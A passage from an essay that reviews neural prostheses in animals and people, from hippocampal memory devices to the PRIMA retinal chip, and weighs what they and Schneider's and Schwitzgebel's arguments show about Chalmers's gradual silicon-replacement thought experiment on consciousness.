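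The living tissue can change too. Five rats received stimulation on 25 to 30 trials in each of 15 sessions. Over time they also improved on the trials without stimulation, and did better than 20 similarly trained rats that had never received any. Evidently, changes in the rats' own brains now provided part of the benefit. If a patient improved in this way, a surgeon could not assume that the device was responsible for all of the improvement.

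### From rats to monkeys

The group then tried the method in monkeys. In one version of the task, a monkey sees a picture, waits, and then picks the same picture out of several. *Facilitation and restoration of cognitive function in primate prefrontal cortex* (2012) describes an experiment in the front part of the cortex, which is important for making decisions. The researchers recorded from cells in layer 2/3 of the cortex and in the deeper layer 5. They used the model to find the patterns of activity in layer 5 that went with correct choices, and stimulated layer 5 in those patterns as the monkey was choosing.

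This improved the monkeys' normal performance and restored their performance after cocaine had disrupted it. The Wake Forest Baptist medical centre's press release *Scientists Use Prosthetic Device to Restore and Improve Impaired Decision-Making Ability* (2012) reports that performance rose to 10 per cent above normal with the drug still active. Hampson attributes the improvement to programming the model to recognise the patterns that occurred when the animals performed correctly. As in the rats, the device was designed to reproduce successful activity, whether or not the tissue would have produced it.

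The 2012 paper calls this a "substitution" of stimulation for the firing of layer 5. For the purposes of gradual replacement, it is closer to coupling, because the stimulation was added to activity that was already there. Cocaine alters how cells in the cortex respond to each other, but it doesn't silence layer 5 or disconnect it from the layers above.

Hampson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Facilitation of memory encoding in primate hippocampus by a neuroprosthesis*, moved to the monkeys' hippocampus, stimulating CA1 while each monkey looked at the picture it would have to remember. This helped on difficult trials, which required the monkey to take in the picture more precisely. According to Discover's *Augmenting Memory With A Neuroprosthesis*, the experiment involved four macaques and compared the model's pattern with a scrambled pattern and with no stimulation. The experiment is a weaker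 test of replacement than the drug experiment in rats, because the stimulation improved a functioning hippocampus.

The monkeys had more to remember than the rats. Opris, Santos and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed encoding of spatial and object categories in primate hippocampal microcircuits*, trained four monkeys to remember either what a picture showed or where it had appeared, depending on the trial. Two to seven pictures then came up, in any of eight positions. Some hippocampal cells responded to a picture's position only when position mattered, and others responded more to one category, such as flowers or buildings. Stimulation with the model's patterns helped the monkeys on both kinds of trial. The patterns may therefore contain somewhat more information than the "left" or "right" that was enough for the rats, though still much less than a person remembers about an ordinary afternoon.

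### Does experience depend on this tissue?

People who have lost the hippocampus on both sides are awake, see normally and can talk about what is in front of them, but they soon forget it. Some also find it hard to imagine new scenes, so their experience may be poorer in some respects. But most of what Chalmers's basketball fan experiences, such as the bright uniforms and the roar of the crowd, would probably survive without a hippocampus. Someone could therefore replace the whole hippocampus with electronics without changing the tissue responsible for those experiences.

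The prefrontal cortex is a more promising but disputed candidate. Some theories of consciousness hold that information becomes conscious when the prefrontal cortex helps make it available to the rest of the brain. Others place experience mainly towards the back of the brain. The 2012 monkey experiment involved tissue that matters for consciousness if the first kind of theory is correct, but it didn't replace any of that tissue.

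None of these experiments added one replacement after another either. Nobody replaced one group of CA1 cells, checked the result and then replaced the next group, with the devices exchanging signals. The repeated sessions in rats gave more stimulation to the same places.

The animals also can't say what the stimulation was like. A monkey that chooses the right picture might remember seeing it, or might find it more attractive than the others without knowing why, so correct choices are poor evidence about what the animal experiences.

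### Linking two areas after an injury

Some devices connect two parts of the brain without modelling anything in between. Chiappalone and colleagues mention a few attempts to restore movement or thinking through a direct "bypass" of the damage. In one, *Restoration of function after brain damage using a neural prosthesis*, Guggenmos and colleagues (2013) injured the primary motor cortex of rats, the area most directly involved in controlling movement. This disrupted communication between motor areas and the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and body position, and made the rats much worse at reaching for and grasping food.

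The device detected spikes in the premotor cortex, a nearby area that the injury had spared, and delivered a pulse of current to the somatosensory cortex after each one. It did this for weeks while the rats went about their normal activities. The rats improved substantially within a week, and after two weeks their reaching was indistinguishable from before the injury. Rats that received pulses unrelated to their own spikes recovered less well, so the recovery depended partly on the link between the two areas.

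This is a clear case of bridging, because the device replaced a connection and did none of the destroyed area's processing. The motor cortex contains many neurons that combine signals from elsewhere and send commands towards the spinal cord, whereas the device turned one spike into one pulse. Other living tissue must have taken over much of the lost work, so the experiment does not meet the condition of equivalent local function, even though the rats' behaviour returned to normal. The researchers also found signs that the stimulation had strengthened the functional connection between the two areas, while BrainBow's bridge had no lasting effect on its culture.

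### A chip that learns to blink

The cerebellum offers a better example of substitution. One of its simpler jobs is to time a learned blink. If an animal repeatedly hears a sound just before a puff of air hits its eye, it starts to close the eye before the puff arrives. The cerebellum receives signals about the sound through the pons and signals about the puff from the inferior olive, the structure whose rhythm Yarom studied with electronic oscillators.

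On the standard account, large neurons called Purkinje cells normally hold back the command to blink. When the puff arrives, synapses onto these cells weaken if they were active shortly before. After enough repetitions, the sound makes the Purkinje cells fire less, which allows the blink to happen at the right time.

Hogri and colleagues (2015), in *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis*, built a chip that follows learning rules of this kind. They connected it to the brains of anaesthetised rats, where it received signals from the cerebellum's input pathways and sent its output to the pathway that closes the eye. Anaesthesia kept the rats from learning by themselves to blink at a sound, but with the chip connected, the sound came to trigger a blink.

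Hogri and colleagues' chip starts without the response and learns it from experience, as the animal would. It thus copies the ability to change synapses, which the solid-state neuron lacks. Because it learns, the chip did not need a recording of a healthy cerebellum performing the task. The MIMO model does need such recordings, which is a problem if the tissue is already damaged, though patterns from a donor might help.

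Of the devices tested in animals here, the cerebellar chip comes closest to meeting the condition of substitution, because it did a job that the rat's cerebellum was not doing. The rat's own cerebellar cells were still alive, as the tissue is while Moravec's button is pressed. The chip matched the local function only narrowly, since it learned one response to one sound, while the real circuit also helps adjust posture, eye movements and much else, often at the same time. Copying a learning rule also doesn't guarantee the same spikes in downstream cells.

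The experiment provides little evidence about experience, mainly because the chip stood in for part of the cerebellum, which neuroscientists widely think contributes little to experience. If a larger version of the chip replaced the entire cerebellum, one small circuit at a time, both sides of the dispute between Chalmers and Searle could expect the patient's experience to stay much the same. The rats were also under anaesthesia, so they presumably had little or no experience for the chip to preserve or remove. And the experimenters installed only one device in each rat, rather than making a series of replacements.

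Still, the cerebellum would be a sensible place to practise gradual replacement, because its circuits repeat the same basic arrangement many times and researchers understand the learned blink unusually well. They could test there whether neighbouring chips work together as the artificial region grows, without first working out where in the brain experience comes from.

### Gradual replacement with living tissue

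The biologist Jean Hébert wants to treat brain damage and ageing by gradually replacing the cortex with new living tissue. He set out the idea in his 2020 book *Replacing Aging*, and in 2024 he joined ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, to pursue it. Surgeons would remove a small piece of cortex, graft in young tissue grown from stem cells, and wait for it to connect with its surroundings before replacing the next piece. The experiments so far have mostly been in mice, where grafted cells can survive and form connections. Unlike the electronic devices, this plan involves replacements that accumulate step by step, and it targets tissue on which experience probably does depend. But the new tissue is still biological, so a biological naturalist could accept a complete success without changing their view. The small steps also serve a different purpose than in Chalmers's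 thought experiment, where the chips do the old neurons' jobs immediately and the replacement is gradual only to create the intermediate cases he wants to ask about. A graft starts without the connections that the old tissue built up over a lifetime, so Hébert's patient would need time between operations for the rest of the brain to take over the missing functions and for the new tissue to learn them. People with slow-growing brain tumours sometimes keep abilities in a similar way, when a sudden injury in the same place would destroy them.

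## Prostheses in people and what their users report

Unlike the rats and monkeys, people with neural prostheses can describe what they experience. Their devices connect to the nervous system at different depths, from the ear and the retina to the visual cortex and the hippocampus. The devices nearest the sense organs do the most to take over the function of dead cells. The deeper ones reach tissue that is more likely to produce experience, but so far they have only stimulated living cells there.

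### Cochlear implants

Surgeons have fitted more than a million cochlear implants. In a healthy ear, about 3,500 inner hair cells in the spiral-shaped cochlea turn vibrations into signals for the auditory nerve. Severe deafness usually comes from the loss of hair cells, while much of the nerve survives. The implant's processor divides the sound from a microphone into frequency bands, and up to 22 electrodes along the cochlea stimulate the nerve directly. With 22 electrodes, each one takes the place of roughly 160 inner hair cells.

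Adults who lost their hearing after learning to speak often describe the first sounds from a cochlear implant as beeps, or as robotic or cartoonish voices. Over the following months speech usually gets clearer, and many users say it also sounds more natural. Many can then follow a conversation in a quiet room, though music and noisy rooms remain difficult. People with an implant in one ear and normal hearing in the other can compare the two. When researchers altered speech played to the hearing ear until it matched what the listener heard through the implant, some chose a muffled voice rather than a robotic one.

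The cochlear implant is by far the most successful of these devices, but it replaces the function of hair cells, which most biologists don't class as neurons. It still relies on the cells of the auditory nerve, the first neurons in the pathway. Retinal implants are a closer match for the thought experiment because they replace the function of photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells of the retina, which are neurons.

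### A chip in place of photoreceptors

In geographic atrophy, a late stage of age-related macular degeneration, the photoreceptors at the centre of the retina die, leaving a blind patch in the middle of the visual field with natural sight around it. *Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system* explains that the retina's inner neurons largely survive, including the bipolar cells, which normally receive the photoreceptors' signals.

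The PRIMA implant is a silicon chip with 378 pixels, measuring two millimetres on each side. Surgeons slide it under the retina, where the photoreceptors used to be.

1. A camera on a pair of glasses records the scene.
2. A pocket computer processes the image and can enlarge it or raise its contrast.
3. The glasses project the image onto the chip in near-infrared light, which the remaining photoreceptors don't detect.
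4. Each pixel converts the light into pulses of current, which stimulate the bipolar cells nearby.

The rest of the retina then processes these signals and passes them to the brain.

*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 38 people with an average age of 79. A year after surgery, three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable for testing. Of the other 32, 26 could read at least ten more letters on a standard eye chart than before surgery. The average gain was 25.5 letters when participants could choose whether to use the glasses, and the largest was 59. One participant read 16 fewer letters with the glasses than before surgery. Without the glasses, average acuity was the same as before surgery, so the gains did not come from the retina recovering.

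Much of the gain depended on the zoom, which could enlarge the image up to 12 times. When the team showed test figures directly on the glasses, without zoom or image processing, average acuity was 20/417, meaning that a user at 20 feet could make out only what a normally sighted person can at 417 feet. That is almost exactly the limit set by the pixel size, so the surviving tissue used nearly all the detail the chip could provide.

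The trial had no control group, and the manufacturer, Science Corporation, designed it and analysed the data. Nineteen participants had serious adverse events, mostly soon after surgery, and most of these resolved. Twenty-seven of the 32 said that they could read letters, numbers or words at home, but a questionnaire about the effects of poor sight on their lives showed no significant change. Holz and colleagues note that the trial was too small to detect a difference on the questionnaire, which may also be too insensitive for people with such poor vision. Science Corp. (2026) has since announced 36-month results, which it says show durable restoration of vision.

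*Brain–Computer Interfaces* reports that all five users in an earlier trial perceived white or yellow patterns in parts of the visual field that had been dark. Sheila Irvine, who took part in the later trial in London, told The Independent that life before the implant was like having two black discs in her vision, and that she can now read prescriptions and do crosswords. Once the chip is on, patients train intensively for several months to interpret the signals, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital, where she had the operation.

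PRIMA meets the condition of substitution, because the photoreceptors are dead and the chip does part of their job. The chip matches their local function only roughly. A photoreceptor releases the neurotransmitter glutamate steadily in the dark and releases less in the light. When glutamate drops, some bipolar cells become more active and others less active, whereas a pulse of current probably excites both kinds. Colour vision also relies on three types of cone (the photoreceptors for daylight), but the chip has only one type of pixel.

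Palanker, Le Mer and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneous perception of prosthetic and natural vision in AMD patients*, found that PRIMA users could simultaneously see with the chip at the centre and with their own photoreceptors around it. This slightly resembles the halfway stage of Chalmers's series, in which Joe's brain is part silicon and part neural. Unlike Joe, though, PRIMA's users can tell that something has changed, as one would expect when the chip sends different signals from the cells it replaced.

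### Vision made of flashes

More detailed descriptions come from users of two older implants, Argus II, which has 60 electrodes, and IRIS II, which has 150. Both sit on the inner surface of the retina and, unlike PRIMA, mostly stimulate the surviving ganglion cells, so they bypass more of the retina's own processing. For *What do blind people "see" with retinal prostheses?* (2021), Erickson-Davis and Korzybska interviewed and observed 16 recipients in Paris and London. Most people who receive these implants can remember natural sight and have retinitis pigmentosa, a group of inherited diseases that gradually destroy the photoreceptors.

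The designers had hoped that each electrode would produce one spot of light, so that many electrodes would form a picture like the bulbs of a scoreboard. Instead, one recipient saw "exploding, pink popcorn", another saw what looked like cheese puffs flying sideways, and a third saw red diamonds, sometimes several from a single electrode. Another reported yellow half circles inside circles. When the therapists repeated the same pulse on the same electrode, he saw something smaller and dimmer.

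With the camera on, all the electrodes could work together, and recipients had to learn which flashes went with which objects. One recipient recognises a car by assembling it like a puzzle from the bumper, hood and window, which reflect light differently. Another identifies a tree from a vertical line with many small flashes above it. One of the more successful recipients said the lines in a test pattern didn't look the way he remembered lines. He had learned to call them linear because he knew they were supposed to be.

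Recipients got better at interpreting the flashes, but the flashes never came to look more like natural vision, even after years of use. Better performance is therefore poor evidence of better experience. Cochlear implant users seem to differ, since many say that the sound itself improves. Everyone Erickson-Davis and Korzybska spoke to found the implant mentally tiring, and one researcher told them that none of 12 recipients he had worked with still used it two years later. Those who kept using it often did so for pleasure, for example to watch leaves shimmer, or for extra sensation while skiing.

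These reports may be too favourable, because everyone wanted to be considered for the next generation of implants and many hesitated to complain in case it hurt their chances. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate how strange their vision was, so that part of their reports is probably reliable.

Adding electrodes doesn't necessarily help. Erickson-Davis and Korzybska found no clear difference between users with 60 electrodes and users with 150. They also cite a comparison that found no significant difference in clinical outcomes between Argus II and Alpha IMS, a chip with 1,500 electrodes that sits under the retina. Still, some users of such chips have done very well. *Subretinal electronic chips allow blind patients to read letters* describes tests of a chip with 1,500 light sensors in three people. One of them, without any training, could name a fork and a knife, read large letters as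 whole words and tell apart shades of grey. *Assessment of the Electronic Retinal Implant Alpha AMS* lists things that users of a related implant said they saw in daily life, including snooker balls, the outlines of windows and a mountain against the setting sun.

Everyone in the dispute should expect visual implants to produce strange vision, because the implants send the brain signals that a healthy retina never sends. Living cortex could turn abnormal signals into abnormal experiences whatever their source. So the "electric" look of artificial vision need not be a sign that silicon produces a different kind of experience, though a biological naturalist might see it as one.

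Research on touch supports this explanation. *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes experiments on people with electrodes in the somatosensory cortex. In one, researchers imitated the neurons' normal response to contact, with a burst of pulses at the beginning and end and fewer in between. Participants could then distinguish 11 levels of sensation instead of 8. In another, participants adjusted the balance between the bursts and the steady pulses between them, and could tell apart sensations such as warm, cool and smooth. The sensations changed with the pattern of pulses even though the electrodes stayed the same, so at least some of the strangeness of prosthetic sensations probably comes from poor signals.

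### Electrodes in the visual cortex

In 1968 Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin reported that stimulating a blind woman's visual cortex made her see phosphenes, small spots of light. Modern cortical implants use the same effect and activate electrodes based on images from a camera. They bypass the eye and optic nerve.

Their results are more modest than PRIMA's. *Advances in neuroprostheses* reports that blind users of Orion, which has 60 electrodes, could locate targets the size of a fist and detect a moving bar. In another project, an array of 100 electrodes produced phosphenes in everyone tested. When researchers activated several electrodes at once, a participant could identify simple letters such as I, L and C. Other researchers activated the electrodes in quick succession, so that a point of light seemed to trace a shape, and participants could recognise more complicated letters such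 as Z and W. An experiment in monkeys used 1,024 electrodes, far more than any human study in the review.

Researchers know less about what it is like to live with a cortical implant. For *Aligning Visual Prosthetic Development With Implantee Needs* (2024), Nadolskis, Turkstra and colleagues interviewed six people with an Argus II or Orion implant and six researchers, because nobody had systematically studied how people use visual implants in everyday life.

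Searle's patient also has hardware in his visual cortex, but his chips take over as the cortex deteriorates. Orion needs living cortex to stimulate, just as the memory device in rats needed living CA1 cells. According to the review, cortical implants might help with most kinds of acquired blindness except those caused by damage to the cortex, which is the kind Searle's patient has. Orion's electrodes reach the kind of tissue that the third condition requires, at least on theories that place visual experience in the visual cortex, but they don't replace any of it.

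### The memory device in patients

The hippocampal prosthesis is the only device here designed to do some of the brain's internal processing. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested it in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to help doctors find the source of their seizures. As in the animal experiments, the device predicted from CA3 activity how CA1 cells should fire, and stimulated CA1 accordingly. It did this while the patient looked at a picture to remember.

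Short-term memory improved by 37 per cent, and a test that also covered longer retention showed a 35 per cent improvement. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) gives both figures relative to baseline, so a patient who would have remembered 50 pictures out of 100 would remember about 68. Mo and colleagues note that the result comes from only eight patients and that nobody has yet established how generally it applies.

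*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* analyses 25 patients from the same pool, some of whom received a newer kind of stimulation. Patients with no history of head injury recognised 81 per cent of the pictures paired with stimulation designed to help and 71 per cent of the pictures without stimulation. Patients with head injuries gained about as much. However, the analysis left out pictures of buildings, because the newer stimulation had always worsened memory for them.

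In a later paper with nearly the same title, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) examined the newer method more closely in 14 epilepsy patients. The original device calculates its pulses from CA3 activity at the time. The newer one uses fixed patterns, one for each of five categories: animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. To make a patient's "animal" pattern, the team recorded hippocampal activity while the patient looked at many pictures, extracted what the animal trials had in common, and removed whatever also appeared in the other categories.

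The patients then saw new pictures, some with the matching stimulation pattern, some with a pattern for a different category, and some without stimulation. Each period of stimulation lasted four seconds and used at most 16 channels. About 15 to 75 minutes later, the patients rated how familiar each picture looked, from 0 to 5. The team counted a picture as remembered if it scored at least 3 and no lower than either of the other two pictures shown with it.

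According to their abstract, memory changed significantly in 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, with gains outnumbering losses by almost two to one. But the detailed results list nine gains and five losses among 67 combinations, or 20.9 per cent. Nearly all the gains were in the six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. When the team combined the categories, three patients did better and four did worse.

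Patterns for the wrong category had effects about as often, with seven gains and nine losses. The team had expected more losses there, and the results lean slightly that way. Each patient had only about seven trials with the matching pattern in each category, which gave the tests a statistical power of about 10 per cent, meaning they would miss a real effect of the expected size about nine times out of ten. With 67 comparisons, about three significant results would also be expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that their codes had low accuracy and that the patterns were less specific to their categories than intended.

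In all of these experiments, the stimulated hippocampus was still in place and had not been silenced, so the device was coupled to it rather than substituting for it. Roeder and colleagues leave open whether their stimulation writes a memory code or strengthens an existing one. If it only strengthens existing codes, it might do nothing in a patient whose hippocampus no longer produces them.

The fixed patterns are also less like a neuron's local function than the 2018 method, because the "animal" pattern is the same for a cat and a whale, regardless of the activity in CA3. The patients' reports provide little evidence about experience, because a familiarity rating shows that a picture seemed familiar, but not whether the patient remembered it in detail or whether looking at it during stimulation felt different.

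### Electrodes and cells

The table compares each device's channel count with the number of cells whose function has been lost. The cell counts are rough anatomical estimates.

| Device | Electrodes or pixels | Cells lost or cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | Up to 22 | About 3,500 inner hair cells in one ear |
| Argus II | 60 | Up to about 100 million photoreceptors in one eye |
| PRIMA | 378 | About 300,000 photoreceptors in the area the chip covers |
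| Orion | 60 | Depends on the cause of blindness; each optic nerve has about a million fibres |
| Memory device | Up to 16 | None lost on purpose; CA1 has more than ten million neurons on each side |

The figure for PRIMA assumes about 80,000 photoreceptors per square millimetre, so each pixel covers an area that once held about 800 of them. Patients have lost more photoreceptors than the chip covers, because they qualify only if the damaged area is wider than the chip. Chalmers's surgeon uses one chip per neuron, and no device here comes close to that ratio. Still, the brain can evidently do more with a few channels for speech than for vision, since 22 electrodes are enough for many people to understand speech, while 60 on the retina give most users little they can rely on.

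### Replacing neurons or supplying them

PRIMA is the best evidence that silicon already replaces neurons in a conscious person. A chip sits in place of the dead cells, and the user sees letters where there used to be a dark patch.

Someone who doubts this can say the chip only delivers signals to the tissue that produces the experience. The bipolar cells, the optic nerve and the whole brain are still biological. On this view PRIMA resembles spectacles, which also change what someone sees without producing any of the experience. A biological naturalist could accept every result in the trial and expect the same of better chips.

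One reply is that photoreceptors are neurons. The retina grows out of the embryonic brain, and anatomists count it as part of the central nervous system. Photoreceptors have synapses and adjust their output in response to signals from neighbouring cells. Spectacles only bend light on its way to these neurons, while PRIMA does part of the work of neurons that have died. PRIMA therefore shows that silicon can do some of the work of neurons in a conscious person, but few people deny this, and Searle didn't.

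The doubter can therefore agree that photoreceptors are neurons and add that visual experience doesn't arise in them. The cerebellum also consists of neurons, yet people born without one are conscious. PRIMA's silicon chip does the job of some neurons, but living tissue further along the visual pathway may still produce the experience.

The implant doesn't meet the condition of accumulation either, because surgeons insert all 378 pixels in one operation. Holz and colleagues suggest that surgeons could later "tile" the damaged area with several chips, so that replacements would at least accumulate within one eye. But these would all be in the retina, and any number of them would leave the visual cortex as biological as before.

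### From input to constituent

Causing an experience is different from being part of the process in the head that constitutes it. A red lamp causes someone to see red, but nobody thinks the lamp is part of that process. Its light triggers a signal in the photoreceptors, which passes through bipolar cells, ganglion cells and the thalamus to the cortex. If experience depends on what happens in the brain, the signal becomes part of the process somewhere along this route.

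One way to look for that place is to bypass a part and see whether the experience can still occur. People who lose their eyes can still dream in pictures, and electrodes in the cortex can make people see flashes of light without using the eye. Some of the retinal implant users had Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who have lost their sight have visual hallucinations. These cases suggest that visual experience doesn't require the photoreceptors or optic nerve to be active at the time.

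The bypass test can be misleading, though. A plane with two engines can fly on one, but both normally help to keep it in the air. Similarly, a part of the brain might contribute to ordinary seeing even if other parts can produce a dream without it. Some philosophers and psychologists, including Alva Noë and Kevin O'Regan, also think seeing is an activity that involves the eyes and their movements as well as the brain. On their view, photoreceptors might be part of what constitutes ordinary sight, in which case PRIMA would already have replaced some of it.

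In 2007, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a different test for whether something is a working part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole mechanism does, and changing what the whole does should change the part. Covering someone's photoreceptors changes what they see, but imagining a red apple has little or no effect on the photoreceptors. Imagining an apple does change activity in the visual cortex, so the visual cortex does better on this test. Critics object that nobody can change an experience without changing the brain in some other way. If so, the test may only show that one part of the brain affects another.

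Neither test is conclusive, but together they suggest that a more informative device would have to replace cells that both receive signals from the rest of the brain and send signals to it, and restore experiences that people can't have without those cells. PRIMA and the cortical implants only send signals inward. The original memory device comes closer because it reads from one region and writes to another, but it does this in a living hippocampus, and most moment-to-moment experience probably doesn't depend on the hippocampus.

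The colour areas of the visual cortex would be a better place to try. Damage there can leave people seeing only in shades of grey, and some of them can no longer imagine or dream in colour. Suppose a device replaced the destroyed tissue, exchanged signals with the surrounding brain tissue, and restored colour to the patient's sight, imagination and dreams. If one could trust the patient's reports, it would be much harder to say that the device merely supplied input, as a camera does.

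A determined doubter could still say that colour experience may arise further into the brain, and that imagination and dreams also need a signal from the colour areas. That might be true, but someone could say the same after every successful replacement, until no living tissue remained to receive the signal. To avoid this, the doubter would have to say before the operation which tissue produces the experience, and what should happen when a device replaces it. If a device that closely matched the local function of the colour areas left a patient able to name colours but unable to see or imagine them, someone who thinks silicon can produce experience would have to count that against their view.

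## Whether a subject's report could settle the matter

Chalmers considers what would happen if surgeons really fitted him with a backup silicon circuit and a switch, then flipped the switch while he stared at an apple. He thinks "there is no point performing the experiment: we know what the result will be". He would report that the apple had looked red throughout. He adds that he would be more convinced than before that organisation determines qualia, and that others would find the evidence hard to dispute, even if it wasn't proof.

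The subject's report doesn't seem to count as evidence. People who think silicon feels nothing expect exactly the same words, so the report gives them no reason to change their minds. Chalmers's own conviction wouldn't help either. If his apple had turned blue, he would be just as convinced that it hadn't, because on his view a person's beliefs also follow from functional organisation.

An imperfect chip is more interesting, because nobody knows beforehand what the patient will say.

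### The chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2016) asks whether microchips can support consciousness, partly because the answer bears on whether AI systems made of them could be conscious. In her example, it is 2045 and a patient visits a company called I,Brain to upgrade an ageing brain. While the patient is awake, surgeons replace a part responsible for some aspect of consciousness with a microchip. If part of the visual field disappears, the patient will probably notice and say so. If nothing changes, that kind of chip can in principle support experience.

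*Artificial You*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of Schneider's 2019 book of the same name, describes a version in which the patient has a tumour in the part to be replaced. In Big Think's *Artificial You*, Schneider says that neuroscientists would check the patient for strange deficits of consciousness like those in Oliver Sacks's books.

A single failure would prove little, since the chip might be badly made. But if engineers kept trying for years and patients always lost something, Schneider thinks we should perhaps conclude that the material can't give rise to consciousness. Even if a chip worked, an AI system made of the same chips might still have the wrong organisation for consciousness, and the result wouldn't apply to chips of a different material or design.

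A reader who commented on Schneider's post pointed out that if the patient loses part of the visual field, this shows only that the chip adds nothing to the patient's own experience. The chip might still have experiences that the patient can't detect, just as someone can't feel what is going on in a friend's head.

Unlike Chalmers, Schneider doesn't assume that the chips are exact copies. She thinks real chips may imitate a minicolumn (a narrow column of about a hundred neurons in the cortex) only crudely, or may process information faster than the original. The magazine's review, however, describes the chip as meant to be functionally isomorphic to the tissue it replaces. If it were, the patient would have to report no change, and the test would be pointless for the reason Chalmers gives. The test therefore needs chips that could go wrong in ways the patient can report.

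### Who the test could convince

*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel 2020) argues that the test has an "audience problem". Schneider doubts that a person with a fully silicon brain would be conscious, even if that person claimed to be. She notes that the chemical differences between carbon and silicon matter for life, so they might matter for consciousness too. She also thinks people do many complicated things without consciousness, such as much of the processing involved in driving, so a silicon brain might do everything that way. Yet she trusts what patients say while surgeons are still replacing their brains. The patient just before the last operation differs from the fully silicon one by a single chip, so it would be odd to believe one and not the other.

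People who doubt that silicon can be conscious have a reason to doubt the patient's report as well, and people who already think it can be don't need the test. Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that sceptics have a reason to doubt the report on any view of introspection, the process by which people find out about their own experiences. Some philosophers think genuine introspection can't be wrong, because the experience is part of the judgement about it. A sceptic who agrees will wonder whether the patient is still introspecting or just producing the same words by some other process. A sceptic who thinks introspection can be wrong will wonder whether the patient's introspection is wrong in this case.

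Udell and Schwitzgebel illustrate the problem with a deliberately simple model of the brain. Suppose a person has an introspection module, which queries other brain regions and forms judgements from the signals they return. One of these regions, B, normally produces the experience of thirst. Surgeons suppress B magnetically and use a chip in its place. When the module queries the chip about thirst, the chip returns the signal that B would have sent. The patient sincerely concludes, "Yes, I'm still feeling thirsty," whether or not they actually feel thirst.

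This example is a stronger objection to the chip test than the comparison with a fully silicon person. In Schneider's original version, surgeons replace only one part of the brain, so the patient is still almost entirely biological and may well be a competent judge in general. Even so, one chip that sends the right signals is enough to mislead the module. Real introspection is surely messier, as Udell and Schwitzgebel admit, but a more realistic model would also need some source of information about B.

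Schneider considers a "sham qualia chip" that makes patients think they still have an experience they have lost. She thinks fooling someone about their visual experience would take a lot of extra engineering, so researchers would try to make a genuine substitute first, and would know if they had settled for a sham. Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that copying what a brain region does could produce the deception without anyone intending it.

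Ordinary product development could have this effect. Suppose a patient complains that the left side of the room looks dim. The engineers find that the chip's output is too weak and correct it, and the complaint stops. They do the same for every later complaint. If silicon can support experience, they may have restored the patient's sight. If it can't, they have built a sham chip in good faith, but the patient is equally satisfied.

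### The same objection to fading qualia

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, applies the audience problem to this argument, which is meant for people who aren't sure whether Robot, Chalmers's fully silicon isomorph, is conscious. These people don't accept Robot's claim to have vivid experiences, so Schwitzgebel asks why they should trust the same claim from Joe, the half-replaced patient.

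Schwitzgebel picks two patients from the middle of the series, one with slightly more silicon than the other. Anyone who thinks Robot feels nothing should think the same of the patient with more silicon, and so should distrust that patient's report. The other patient differs only slightly, so it isn't clear why their report should be any more trustworthy. One could extend trust from ordinary people towards Robot, or distrust from Robot towards ordinary people, and Schwitzgebel sees no reason to prefer either direction.

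Schwitzgebel had already made a related objection to the dancing qualia argument in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010). He describes an introspection module near the front of the brain that gets its information from the visual cortex at the back. If the back changes so that the experience is different but the signals to the front are the same, the patient will naturally fail to notice.

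The 2024 version compares this to looking at a tree. Someone with good eyesight can normally tell that a tree 15 metres away is green. But if somebody puts a red tree there, with a device that turns its light green, the person will call that tree green too. The person's eyesight is still good, but the device has removed the usual connection between the tree's colour and the light that reaches the eye.

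A critic might say that nobody experiences red unless the introspection module registers red. Schwitzgebel answers that the surgeons could then put the switch in the module. The patient's experience would change along with the part used to judge it, and the patient would have no concept or memory suited to noticing the difference. He compares this to seeing a shade of maroon, blinking, and then seeing a very slightly different shade, a change people often miss because their memory for colour isn't precise enough. A change from red to green is far bigger, so the comparison shows how such a failure could happen but not that it would.

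Schwitzgebel doesn't think silicon is incapable of experience. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), he supports a conclusion similar to Chalmers's with an argument he developed with Jeremy Pober. If the universe contains a thousand or more species that build cities and talk to each other, it would be a suspicious coincidence for humans to be the only conscious ones, or nearly so. We should therefore assume that many different materials can support consciousness. This argument doesn't depend on trusting a patient's report, but it can't establish whether any particular chip can support consciousness.

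### What a defender can say

A defender of Chalmers can reply that the fading argument doesn't assume that Joe's report is true. Chalmers supposes that Joe's experience has faded, infers that Joe is wrong about it, and finds this implausible in a rational, conscious person. The same principle doesn't apply to Robot, because if Robot feels nothing, then, as Chalmers says, "there is nobody in there to be wrong". This is a reason to treat the two cases differently, however similar their brains are.

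Schwitzgebel's simple model still explains how Joe could be wrong. The defender's best response is that the same explanation threatens everybody's knowledge of their own experience. If Joe's judgements depend only on signals that would be the same with or without the experience, an ordinary person's judgements presumably do too. It would then be hard to dismiss Chalmers's warning that everyone's qualia might already be dancing as the molecules in their neurons change.

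The example of the tree doesn't remove this worry. If I suspect that a device is changing the light, I can walk past it and look at the tree from the other side. But nobody can check whether their introspection is working by observing their own experience in some other way. A sceptic who says that introspection works in living brains but fails in Joe's therefore needs to explain the difference.

A sceptic could answer that experience depends on some property that all living neurons share and silicon lacks, such as metabolism. A neuron's metabolism continues while its molecules are replaced, so ordinary people's experiences would be stable and their signals would normally match them. Joe's chips would break this connection between signals and experiences. Ordinary introspection would then be reliable even though Joe's is not, but this answer works only if there is independent evidence that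 experience depends on the property. Without that evidence, the sceptic has chosen the property just to get the desired result.

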